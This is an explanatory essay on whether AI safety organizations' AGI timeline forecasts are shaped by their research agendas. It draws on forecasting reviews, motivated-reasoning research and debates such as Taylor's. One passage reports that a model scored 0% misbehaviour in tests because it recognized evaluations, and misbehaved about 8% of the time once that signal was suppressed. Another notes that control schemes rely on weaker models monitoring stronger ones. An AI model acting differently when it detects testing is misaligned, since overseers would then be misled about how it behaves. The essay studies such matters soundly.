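# Motivated AI timelines: when forecasts fit the work an AI safety organization already does

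## Timelines, takeoff and research agendas: how they depend on each other

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Much of its work concerns systems more capable than today's, so organizations in the field have to estimate when such systems will arrive and how quickly they will improve after that. They use these estimates to help decide what to work on. Some people in the field suspect that organizations also come to believe the forecasts that make their existing work look worthwhile. They have raised this suspicion about forecasts of both early and late arrival. It is hard to assess, because a sensible organization that chose its work based on its forecast would also have work that fits the forecast.

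### AGI, timelines and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though forecasters' exact definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, lists eight. One requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work, and a stricter one requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The related term "transformative AI" is defined by effects on the world, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for the stretch inside the cloud and will later agree that they have climbed above it, but nobody can name the step at which they entered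 it. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether current AI is in the cloud.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI or a similar milestone arrives. People often give only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. "Short" timelines put the milestone within about ten years and "long" ones put it several decades away. The median doesn't show how wide the distribution is. Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but the middle 80% of his distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He gave the same median in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, and added that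 he could not rule out nine months.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less and a slow one lasts years or decades, though usage varies. Sarma and colleagues recount that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes to days, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano called takeoff slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Timelines and takeoff are separate questions, because AGI could come soon and then improve gradually, or come late and improve explosively.

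### Two kinds of agenda

An agenda is the work an organization hires people and raises money to do, together with its explanation of how that work reduces risk. Two kinds of agenda differ greatly in how long they take to produce useful results.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealized reasoning and goal-directed systems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, an early statement of it by Soares and Fallenstein at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out problems such as decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to assign degrees of belief to mathematical statements one has not yet proved). *My research agenda in agent foundations* likens the goal to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church-Turing thesis, which did something similar for computing. Researchers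 hope to develop a mathematical account of what an agent is, which they could use to work out how agents may act and how to build them safely.

This takes time because much of the work is finding the right question. *Our research agenda*, from the agent foundations group Dovetail, warns that its problems lack well-defined success criteria, so researchers first have to find definitions that others will accept as capturing the relevant properties of AI systems. The group also says it is betting on mathematics over experiments with existing models.

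Near-term empirical work consists of such experiments and should yield usable safety methods within months or a few years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in tests. This was suspiciously good, because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers partly suppressed its internal signal for "this is an evaluation", the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, argues for this sort of work, which researchers can check against today's models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team now favors research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

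We learn the most about AGI from such experiments if AGI resembles the models they use, which is more likely if AGI comes soon. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the general point that safety research on current machine learning is more likely to be relevant when timelines are short. *Balancing Rigor and Utility: A Review of a Pragmatic Vision* finds that the DeepMind team's approach relies on the same premise.

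### The break-even point

The choice of research agenda can depend strongly on the forecast, as a small example shows. Suppose that theory, such as agent foundations, is worth 10 units of risk reduction if AGI is more than 15 years off and nothing if it comes sooner. Empirical work is worth 4 units if AGI comes sooner and 1 otherwise. If *p* is the probability that AGI comes sooner, theory has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) and empirical work has an expected value of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. The two are equal when 10 − 10*p* = 1 + 3*p*, so *p* = 9/13, or about 0.69.

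| Probability that AGI comes within 15 years | Value of theory | Value of empirical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.69 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

A drift from 0.8 to 0.6 reverses the verdict. Nobody has to go from thinking AGI imminent to thinking it remote; both numbers say that it will probably come within 15 years. Serious forecasters do fall on opposite sides of the line. Kokotajlo's distribution puts about 76% on the years before 2037, which on these payoffs favors experiments. Ord's median of 2038 suggests a figure only somewhat above one half for the next 15 years, which would favor theory. (They are forecasting slightly different things, so the comparison is loose.)

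The dependence is weaker for work that produces results sooner. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which needs about five years to have real impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of coming within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On the same forecast, a project that needed twelve years would lose half its value. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for timelines.

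The payoffs are also disputed estimates, including the zero assigned to theory when AGI comes early. Nesov, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that even a hopelessly incomplete theoretical agenda could be handed over to AI researchers once they exist. If that makes theory worth 2 in the early case, the break-even probability of early AGI rises from 0.69 to 9/11, about 0.82, and a group that puts the probability at 0.8 should stay with theory. A commenter asked whether this argument was itself motivated reasoning, since people invested in long-horizon theory would look for reasons why it still matters on short timelines. The question is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

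Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) first considers how much good a given effort would do if a scenario came true, which it calls leverage, and only then how likely the scenario is. It roughly estimates that a future in which humanity avoids an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if this happens by the end of 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later scenario would therefore have to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the earlier one to have equal leverage.

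Funders' priorities also depend on timelines and takeoff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled a summary of the hypotheses that his team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated as drivers of its priorities: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The first two concern timelines and takeoff. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simple mathematical model to derive that the sooner AGI comes, the faster a funder should spend.

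### Why takeoff speed matters as well

Empirical researchers usually expect to try a method on one generation of models, see what breaks, and fix it before the next. A fast takeoff leaves little time for that. Forethought adds that many plans for controlling powerful AI rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor and help train stronger ones, and that these plans work less well when capabilities increase quickly.

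The example can be extended to include takeoff speed. Suppose that a fast takeoff cuts the value of empirical work in the early case from 4 to 1, and let *s* be the probability that takeoff is slow if AGI comes early. Empirical work is now worth 1 + 3*ps*, and the break-even point becomes *p* = 9/(10 + 3*s*). A group certain of a slow takeoff keeps the old threshold of 0.69, while a group certain of a fast one should do theory unless *p* is above 0.9. If both groups put *p* at 0.8, the first should do empirical work and the second should do theory, even though they agree about when AGI is likely to come.

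An organization could therefore justify its agenda with its forecast of when AGI will arrive or of how fast takeoff will be, and bias could affect either forecast. The two forecasts also tend to be correlated. Forethought expects slower takeoffs on longer timelines, partly because if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, both AGI and the progress beyond it will take longer.

### What makes a timeline motivated

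A group's timeline is motivated if the group would have made a different forecast from the same evidence had its work been different. For example, a theory group might put *p* at 0.6. If the same people, with the same papers and test results, would still say 0.6 while running an empirical laboratory, their forecast is not motivated, even if it suits their work. If they would say 0.8, it is motivated, and the gap of 0.2 measures how much their work has shifted the forecast. The definition also applies to an empirical laboratory at 0.8 whose members would have said 0.6 as theorists.

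The phrase "the same people" matters because a real laboratory would have hired different staff, many of whom would already have had shorter timelines. People choose jobs and agendas that suit beliefs they already hold, and this sorting can produce a close match between forecasts and work even if no one's judgment is biased.

The definition also does not require dishonesty. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing, so a group that does it believes the number it gives. A group that tells donors 0.8 while planning on 0.6 is lying. Honest error is also different, because the forecast would have been just as wrong whatever the group worked on. A motivated forecast can turn out right by luck, so whether AGI arrives in a given year will not by itself show who was biased.

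A group can plan for early AGI without thinking it likely. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they rate its probability as low, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. A group at *p* = 0.2 might work on the early case because so few others are ready for it. This isn't motivated reasoning as long as the group keeps reporting 0.2. Ord describes a related mistake, in which someone hears that experts are uncertain and feels free to adopt whichever credible date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that credible too.

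### Why AGI forecasts are hard to check

In many fields such a bias would show up quickly. A weather forecaster who shaded the chance of rain to please an employer would have a visibly bad record within months. AGI forecasters have no comparable record, because there is no agreed past case of AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' or from predictions that had already failed. Some forecasters do well on short-term, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass a given score by a given date. That is some evidence of skill, but nobody knows how far it carries over to a vague question that won't be settled for years.

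Definitions leave even more room for motivated forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, though a casual reader might take these milestones for the same thing. Even within one definition, a change of wording can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. In early 2026, the median AGI forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033, but its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. A group that wanted an earlier or later date could get one by choosing a different definition, without misreading any evidence.

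The formal models still require judgment. One influential type estimates how much computation the human brain performs and then projects when AI developers will be able to afford as much. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the biological assumptions move the projected date by decades. Few outsiders have tried to reproduce these models or find flaws in them. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

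## The view that organizations' interests shape their timelines

Because so little evidence constrains AI timelines, an organization's interests could change its forecast a lot. In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that interests were already pushing forecasts across the AI field toward short timelines.

### Taylor's argument

Taylor first argues that funders reward people who give short timelines. Someone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth that much, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is achievable soon. One of her examples is the Human Brain Project, whose founder said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later gave the project a great deal of money, but no one had simulated a human brain by 2019.

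She then turns to secrecy. Some people who expected AGI soon would not give all their reasons, because the reasons might help someone build it even sooner. Outsiders can't check such a claim, because an organization with no private reasons could publish the same statement as one with excellent reasons.

Taylor's last piece of evidence is how AI researchers treated critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had argued for years that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, could not reason. Taylor looked at researchers' replies to him on Twitter and found that few said he was wrong. She argued that if they already knew deep learning couldn't reason, they had reason to expect AGI later, and outsiders who expected it soon had been duped. She also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", a point of runaway AI progress, within ten years.

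The part about critics is the weakest. One of the researchers she quoted replied that she had left out the context and that he was considerably more skeptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was, so he can hardly have been criticizing Marcus to protect short timelines. Forecasters can also have an innocent reason to keep their reasoning private. If someone expects AGI soon because two techniques would work well together, saying so might lead somebody to combine them. But as one reader pointed out, a forecaster in that position can still publish the probability distribution and say roughly how much of the reasoning is private, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust.

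### Investment as both a result of forecasts and evidence for them

The argument about money is stronger, and for AI companies, forecasts and investment partly reinforce each other. A company that forecasts early AGI attracts investors, and forecasters then treat the investment as a sign that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues list capital investment among the inputs with predictive value, because investors are making informed bets with their own money. They also write that influential forecasting models increasingly shape investment in AI.

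The investment is new evidence if the investors examined the technology for themselves. But if they relied on the company's forecast, anyone who counts both the forecast and the investment is counting one opinion twice. Suppose the forecast justifies doubling the odds of AGI by a certain date. Someone who started at 50% should move to 67%. If they double the odds again because investors followed the company, they end up at 80%.

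The investment also pays for chips and researchers, which bring AGI closer, so a self-serving forecast might prove accurate partly because investors believed it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. That would remove the forecasters' own stake, but they would still be using investment figures that the companies' forecasts had helped produce.

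### Urgency and slow research

Safety nonprofits can gain from urgency even though they don't sell AGI. One of Taylor's readers observed that think tanks and universities are in the business of giving advice, and that a technology with great promise and great dangers makes people want more advice. Donors also have more reason to give this year if the danger is close.

An organization's research agenda may give it an interest in long timelines, even though short ones help it raise funds. In the earlier example, a theory group that raises *p*, its probability of AGI within 15 years, from 0.6 to 0.8 makes its cause look more urgent but halves the value of its own research. The same change raises the value of an empirical laboratory's work, so the laboratory's funding and agenda both give it an interest in short timelines.

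So if interests shape forecasts, empirical laboratories should err toward early dates, while theory groups could err either way. A theory group can see the problem as urgent and still justify its agenda if it also believes in a fast takeoff, since under the payoffs given earlier, a group certain of a fast takeoff should stay with theory until *p* reaches 0.9. A theory group with short timelines could therefore still have a convenient forecast, though this is not evidence that any group reasons this way.

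People also have non-financial interests. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety and charitable giving, wrote that many safety researchers come from machine learning and enjoy it. "Unsurprisingly," he wrote, they often conclude that machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause in AI development would take that work away from them, so he wondered whether those who oppose a pause do so on ethical grounds or to protect their careers. He warned readers that they might not be able to trust him either, and listed some of his moral views that could skew his judgment.

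Dickens was talking about the choice of research, and applying the argument to timelines requires a further step. Experiments on current models are worth most if AGI comes soon, so researchers who want to believe these experiments are valuable have a reason to want AGI to be near.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that many colleagues clearly care about catastrophic risk, since they worry aloud that their work isn't focused on it enough and could find enjoyable machine learning work in many other places. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but they could still be biased, because a researcher who badly wants to reduce the risk has more reason to hope that the work they are good at reduces it.

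### How honest people reach a convenient forecast

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the psychological research and proposed that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and accept it only if they find enough. A student who hopes to do well might remember past successes more readily than failures, and then work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. The student doesn't notice that the search was slanted, or that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from other psychologists.

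People also need a plausible case for what they want to believe, which limits the bias. Kunda notes that strong arguments often force people to accept conclusions they dislike. Someone who wants AGI to be near or far seldom meets an argument that strong, because respectable models and surveys support dates decades apart. They can also choose a definition of AGI that gives the date they prefer, and even forecasts that use a single definition can support either view. AI researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labor was 2116, which Sarma and colleagues report was 48 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. A group could cite the date as evidence that AGI is far off, or the shift as evidence that timelines are shortening fast.

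Critics in the 1970s objected that experiments on motivated reasoning never isolated the motive. People who expect to succeed may be drawing on what they already believe about themselves. Experiments in which the researcher assigns the stakes avoid this problem. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, describes one by Mayraz, who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them to predict that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. Since Mayraz assigned the roles, the difference can't be explained by people choosing roles that fit their existing beliefs. This comparison is close to the one that defines a motivated timeline.

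Other experiments that Bénabou cites show that the bias arises when people respond to new information. Researchers gave participants several rounds of accurate information about how their IQ ranked against other people's. Participants adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and closer to the right amount after good news. The bias disappeared when the rank was random and so reflected nothing about them.

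The same habit could lead two groups of forecasters to different forecasts even if neither ever says anything false. Suppose a theory group and an empirical laboratory both begin with *p* at 0.7, then read equal numbers of findings for and against early AGI. Each finding should double or halve the odds. Each group takes the findings it likes at face value. It looks harder for flaws in the ones it dislikes, finds some, and gives those findings half their proper weight, so two of them shift its odds only as much as one should.

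| Findings on each side | Unbiased group | Theory group | Empirical laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

After four findings, the groups are already on opposite sides of the break-even point of 0.69. Two groups reading more of the same evidence would normally move closer together, but these groups move further apart. Each of their criticisms could be sound, since most papers have flaws. Their mistake is that they don't look for flaws in the papers they like.

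Accountability helps in some cases. Kunda describes experiments in which people relied less on first impressions when they expected to justify their judgments to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. An organization that asks its staff to defend a forecast after they have absorbed the evidence may get a better defense of the same forecast.

Hiring and turnover can keep an organization's forecast from changing even if every member weighs evidence fairly. Applicants who share the forecast find the work more appealing, managers find it easier to picture them in the job, and staff who come to disagree are more likely to leave. New employees may also defer to senior colleagues, which is reasonable because senior colleagues usually know more. But employees who adopt the founder's forecast out of deference add no evidence for it, and the founder may mistake their agreement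 for confirmation.

### When denial spreads

Bénabou built a model in which denial spreads through a group although everyone sees the same news and nobody learns anything from anyone else's opinion. The members work on a joint project. Each decides whether to put in effort, which has a cost, and later receives

θ[α*e* + (1 − α)*ē*]

Here *e* is 1 if the member works and 0 if not, and *ē* is the average effort of the others. The share of the payoff that depends on colleagues is 1 − α. The project's value, θ, is θ_H if the news about it is good, which has probability *q*, and θ_L if the news is bad. A value of zero means the project is no better than the alternative, so if θ_L is negative, each member would be better off if the others stopped after bad news.

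Members also feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome. After bad news, each can accept it and stop working, or explain it away and stay hopeful at the risk of wasting effort. The choice depends partly on how their colleagues react. If θ_L is negative, colleagues who carry on make the member's future worse. Accepting the news then means accepting that damage too, so the member has more reason to deny the news. If θ_L is positive, the colleagues' misplaced optimism still does some good, which makes the news easier to accept, so denial by some members tends to discourage denial by others. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

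The same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

and if its members care about feeling hopeful to an intermediate degree. The left side measures the appeal of believing in the project whatever colleagues do. The right side measures the additional appeal of not having to think about the harm that deluded colleagues are causing.

Suppose that θ_H is 10, θ_L is −5 and *q* is 0.8. The left side is 0.2 × 15 = 3 and the right side is 5(1 − α), so the condition holds only if more than 60% of each member's payoff depends on colleagues. If that share is 80%, the right side is 4, and two identical groups could receive the same news and end up with opposite beliefs. If it is 40%, the right side is 2, and the model has only one outcome. Raising *q* to 0.9 lowers the left side to 1.5 and the threshold to 30%, so groups that had good reason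 to be confident at the start meet the condition more easily.

Bénabou extends the model to hierarchies. A leader's decisions usually affect the staff much more than any employee's decisions affect the leader, so the staff tend to follow the leader into realism or denial. He also explains why an organization might protect dissenters in advance, even though all its members would rather ignore them once bad news arrives.

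The paper isn't about AI, but its model might apply to AI safety organizations. The project would be the organization's research agenda, and for a theory group the bad news would be evidence that AGI will come before the theory is ready. The model predicts the most trouble in close-knit groups whose members have specialized skills and few other places to go. This fits a small agent foundations group better than an empirical team whose members could move to another machine learning job, though the empirical team may still have a large stake in its colleagues' choices if it works at an AI company and owns shares in it. In either case, denial should be contagious only if θ_L is negative, meaning that each member is harmed when the others persist despite bad news. A theory group that persists too long wastes years that its members could have spent on something better, but it isn't obvious that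 each member suffers much from the others' persistence.

Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated beliefs at the level of a whole firm or market. He relied on histories of failures such as NASA's space shuttle disasters and the collapse of Enron. His best evidence that such beliefs can be sincere comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than real estate lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, risking their own money on the belief that suited their business. Analysts at the banks that issued these securities understood fairly well what would happen to the securities if house prices fell, but thought a fall very unlikely. An AI safety group could likewise describe in detail what early AGI would mean for its agenda, and be biased only about how likely early AGI is.

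### Do researchers' leanings change their findings?

Timelines come from technical models as well as intuition, so it matters whether people's leanings also affect technical work. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for social welfare programs. Before the researchers began, the organizers asked them whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

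Teams that favored immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The raw gap between their average estimates was 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, it rose to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. A gap of that size spans the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. About two-thirds of it came from combinations of five decisions, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, both of which are defensible.

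An earlier analysis of the same experiment, which Breznau co-wrote, found that the researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau think it went wrong by holding the teams' design decisions constant. If researchers' leanings affect their results through those decisions, holding the decisions constant hides that effect.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged Borjas and Breznau's own finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They reported that the analysis had in effect left out 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. As the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains, the adjustment for disciplines compared teams within categories, and each of the four was alone in its category, so there was nothing to compare it with. When Auspurg and Brüderl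 redrew the categories to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, all of which kept Borjas and Breznau's main choices.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny making a coding error and see no reason to change their conclusions. They had run 883 versions of the analysis themselves and found an effect in 88% of them, though by a looser standard of significance. The two sides disagree about which analyses are reasonable, so each can say that its result survives most reasonable ones.

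The effect depends heavily on the adjustment for disciplines, and only nine of the teams opposed immigration, so it is weak evidence that leanings change findings. The organizers also didn't assign the leanings, so it is hard to tell what caused what. Neither side disputes how widely the estimates varied. Competent researchers with identical data reached opposite answers through defensible choices. AGI forecasters don't share a dataset, so they have at least as much room for bias, though this doesn't show that they are biased.

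### Could someone write the opposite essay?

The blogger Scott Alexander objected to Taylor's essay on this point. He imagined someone who called the Democratic Party a scam because family ties, demographics and advertising bias people toward it, without asking whether the same forces bias other people toward the Republicans. These biases could all be real without being evidence about which party deserves support. He thought someone could have written an equally compelling essay about bias toward long timelines. If so, Taylor's essay gives readers no reason to change their minds.

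Suppose a capable critic could write a convincing essay about bias toward short timelines 95% of the time if the field had that bias and 90% of the time if it didn't. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance of bias before reading the essay should raise that only to about 51%. The essay would be much stronger evidence if critics usually failed to write a convincing one when there was no bias.

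Taylor replied that they would fail. She didn't think she could have written an equally compelling essay about bias toward long timelines without lying. She added that courts let people present a case for one side and then judge how strong it is. She also said that finding a pressure toward long timelines would not remove the pressure toward short ones.

Another reader then outlined an essay making the opposite case, that researchers had motives to favor long timelines. According to this outline, researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew their money, were afraid of hype. They saw long timelines as the scientifically respectable view, and several of the most famous had said publicly that AGI was far away. Taylor had already agreed, in reply to Alexander, that there was some pressure toward mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines.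 Critics have since made a similar accusation about Open Philanthropy's long timelines.

Taylor is right that the existence of one pressure doesn't cancel another. But to know which direction forecasts are biased in, we have to know which pressure is stronger, and neither side had measured them. Alexander suggested starting with a survey asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. If many more of them were hiding short timelines than long ones, the social pressure would be toward long ones.

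They also argued about the words "scam" and "lie". Alexander didn't want to apply them to people who honestly report a biased conclusion. Taylor answered that she didn't know how far Bernie Madoff, who ran a famous investment fraud, was conscious of lying, and that such schemes work in the same way regardless. Still, it matters which one we are dealing with. Liars know what they really think and could correct the forecast if they chose to, while people who have fooled themselves have no better number to give. (AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than Taylor's side of the argument expected, but a biased forecast can turn out right.)

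### Mechanize and MIRI

Interests are hard to compare even with dollar figures attached. One example is a later exchange, which was more about how dangerous AI is than when it will arrive. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that openly wants to speed up AI, had criticized a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who believe that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity. One reader accused the founders of motivated reasoning. Another replied that MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, depended on the opposite belief, because donors would probably stop giving if the two announced that the risk was very low.

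The temptation depends on how much more people earn with their present view than they would if they gave it up, so a salary alone isn't much evidence of it. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could probably earn more by going back, so for him the difference may be negative. Some readers thought Yudkowsky could easily make $600,000 elsewhere, while others thought he had few skills an AI company would pay for. One reader estimated that an endorsement from the two men would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, while another suspected that it might harm the company.

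The founders of Mechanize could become billionaires if the company succeeds, so their stake looks larger. One of them replied that essays about AI risk did little to improve their chances of that, and that someone who cared only about money could have kept quiet. Another reader answered that publishing the essays was evidence against deception, but much weaker evidence against self-deception, since people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about themselves.

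Yudkowsky said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would have enough savings to feel free to change his mind. A gift like this reduces the financial cost of doing so, but he would still risk his reputation and friendships. The Mechanize founder thought that such social pressures generally matter more than money, and pointed out that many billionaires advocate higher taxes. If so, comparing salaries with possible fortunes leaves out the larger influence on both organizations.

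Both sides also appealed to the history of their views. The founder had been arguing against AI risk and against a pause since at least 2023, before planning to start a company. Even MIRI's critic in the exchange dated Yudkowsky's main views to about 2005. The founder and Yudkowsky therefore probably did not first adopt these beliefs for the money they now stand to make, though their work could still make them slower to change their minds.

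## The view that people choose work to fit their timelines

The Mechanize founder's beliefs came before the company. AI safety researchers may also often form a forecast first and then choose work that suits it. If so, that choice alone could make forecasts match agendas.

### A gap without bias

Suppose 1,000 AI safety researchers have median timelines spread evenly from 5 to 45 years, and none has chosen an agenda yet. Those with medians below 20 years take up near-term empirical work, and the rest take up theory. The median timelines of the 375 empirical researchers then average 12.5 years, and those of the 625 theorists average 32.5. Anyone who surveyed them would find a 20-year gap between the groups, even though nobody had changed their forecast.

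The gap would be the same whether people switched to theory at 10 years or at 30. Both averages would move, but they would stay 20 years apart, because each is the midpoint of its group's part of a 40-year range. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much the researchers initially disagreed.

Real people also choose work for other reasons, such as talent. If half of the researchers ignored timelines but split between the two agendas in the same proportions, the groups' average forecasts would be 18.75 and 28.75 years, still ten years apart. Motivated reasoning could produce a similar pattern. If all 1,000 had started with forecasts of 25 years, chosen their work by tossing a coin, and then shifted their forecasts ten years in the direction that suited their work, the averages would be 15 and 35. We could not tell from a single survey of the two groups which of these had happened.

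Even for one person, it can be hard to tell whether the forecast or the strategy came first, because the order in which they present the two doesn't settle it. Tsvi, who writes about AI risk on the AI Alignment Forum, begins *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* with a forecast that gives AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median of about 2075. He thinks AGI needs new ideas about intelligence, many of which have to come one after another, so extra researchers barely speed them up. He then recommends more work that would pay off in 20 or 50 years, such as enhancing human intelligence. We would expect this order if people choose work to fit their timelines. But in a later dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he starts from the strategy. He thinks the field puts too much effort into plans that help only if AGI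 comes within ten years, and says he therefore wants to argue against confidence in such early dates. That may only be his reason for arguing in public, since he had already published the forecast.

### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found a gap of about the same size in real forecasts. It started with a collection of 95 public predictions of human-level AI that MIRI had commissioned. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group removed duplicates, survey results and some other entries, added a few predictions, and ended up with 65. It then classified the forecasters by what they worked on, counting those who worked specifically on general intelligence as AGI researchers.

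| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

From each statement, AI Impacts inferred the first year by which the forecaster thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist. These years are rough because few forecasters gave a probability.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes at least part of the 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers to people's choice of field. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialize in AGI. The people who know most about AGI would therefore tend to have expected it early even before they studied it.

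Choosing work to fit timelines can make a group wrong even if its members are honest and competent. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that if forecasters make random errors in both directions but only the optimists enter a field, the field's forecasts will be too early. Suppose that AGI in the example really is 25 years away. The 1,000 researchers are right on average, but the smaller empirical group is 12.5 years too early and the larger theory group is 7.5 years too late. AI Impacts similarly reasoned that most of the bias should lie with AGI researchers, since they are a small part of AI research. Because AI and AGI researchers make most of the public predictions, it thought those predictions were probably too early overall, by roughly decades.

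Twenty-nine researchers is a small sample for that conclusion. A colleague classified them mostly from his own knowledge of the field and probably already knew some of their predictions. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier than the others. People tended to predict that human-level AI was a similar number of years away regardless of when they made the prediction, so if the AGI researchers had made theirs five years earlier on average, that could account for about five of the 18 years.

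AI Impacts cautioned that expertise was hard to rule out as an explanation, and that wishful thinking or self-serving bias might also contribute. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, tried to separate the explanations by the shape of the forecasts. If AGI researchers were overconfident about their own projects, their predicted waits might be half as long as everyone else's. If the gap came from sorting, their dates should look like the earliest dates given by other AI researchers. If they knew more, their dates might fall in a narrower band. These explanations would all produce similar curves and roughly fit the data, but Grace found it hard to imagine that sorting caused none of the gap.

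The dataset is evidence against one possible motive, a strong wish to live to see AGI. People with that wish would have to predict shorter waits as they got older, but the correlation between forecasters' ages and their predicted waiting times was −0.017, practically zero. This correlation is not evidence about whether careers or funding influence forecasts.

In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed this kind of selection as a limitation of expert surveys, citing AI Impacts. But the dataset is only indirect evidence about AI safety, because AGI researchers and safety researchers are different groups. Surveys of safety staff would be a more direct test.

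### What insiders may know

People who work with the newest models may also have earlier timelines because they see progress first. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, says in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of AI. In January 2025, those leaders put the chance of AGI by 2026 at about 25%, though it was unclear what they meant by AGI. Safety researchers at those companies may also see some of the next generation early, while a theorist at a small nonprofit usually has to wait for the release.

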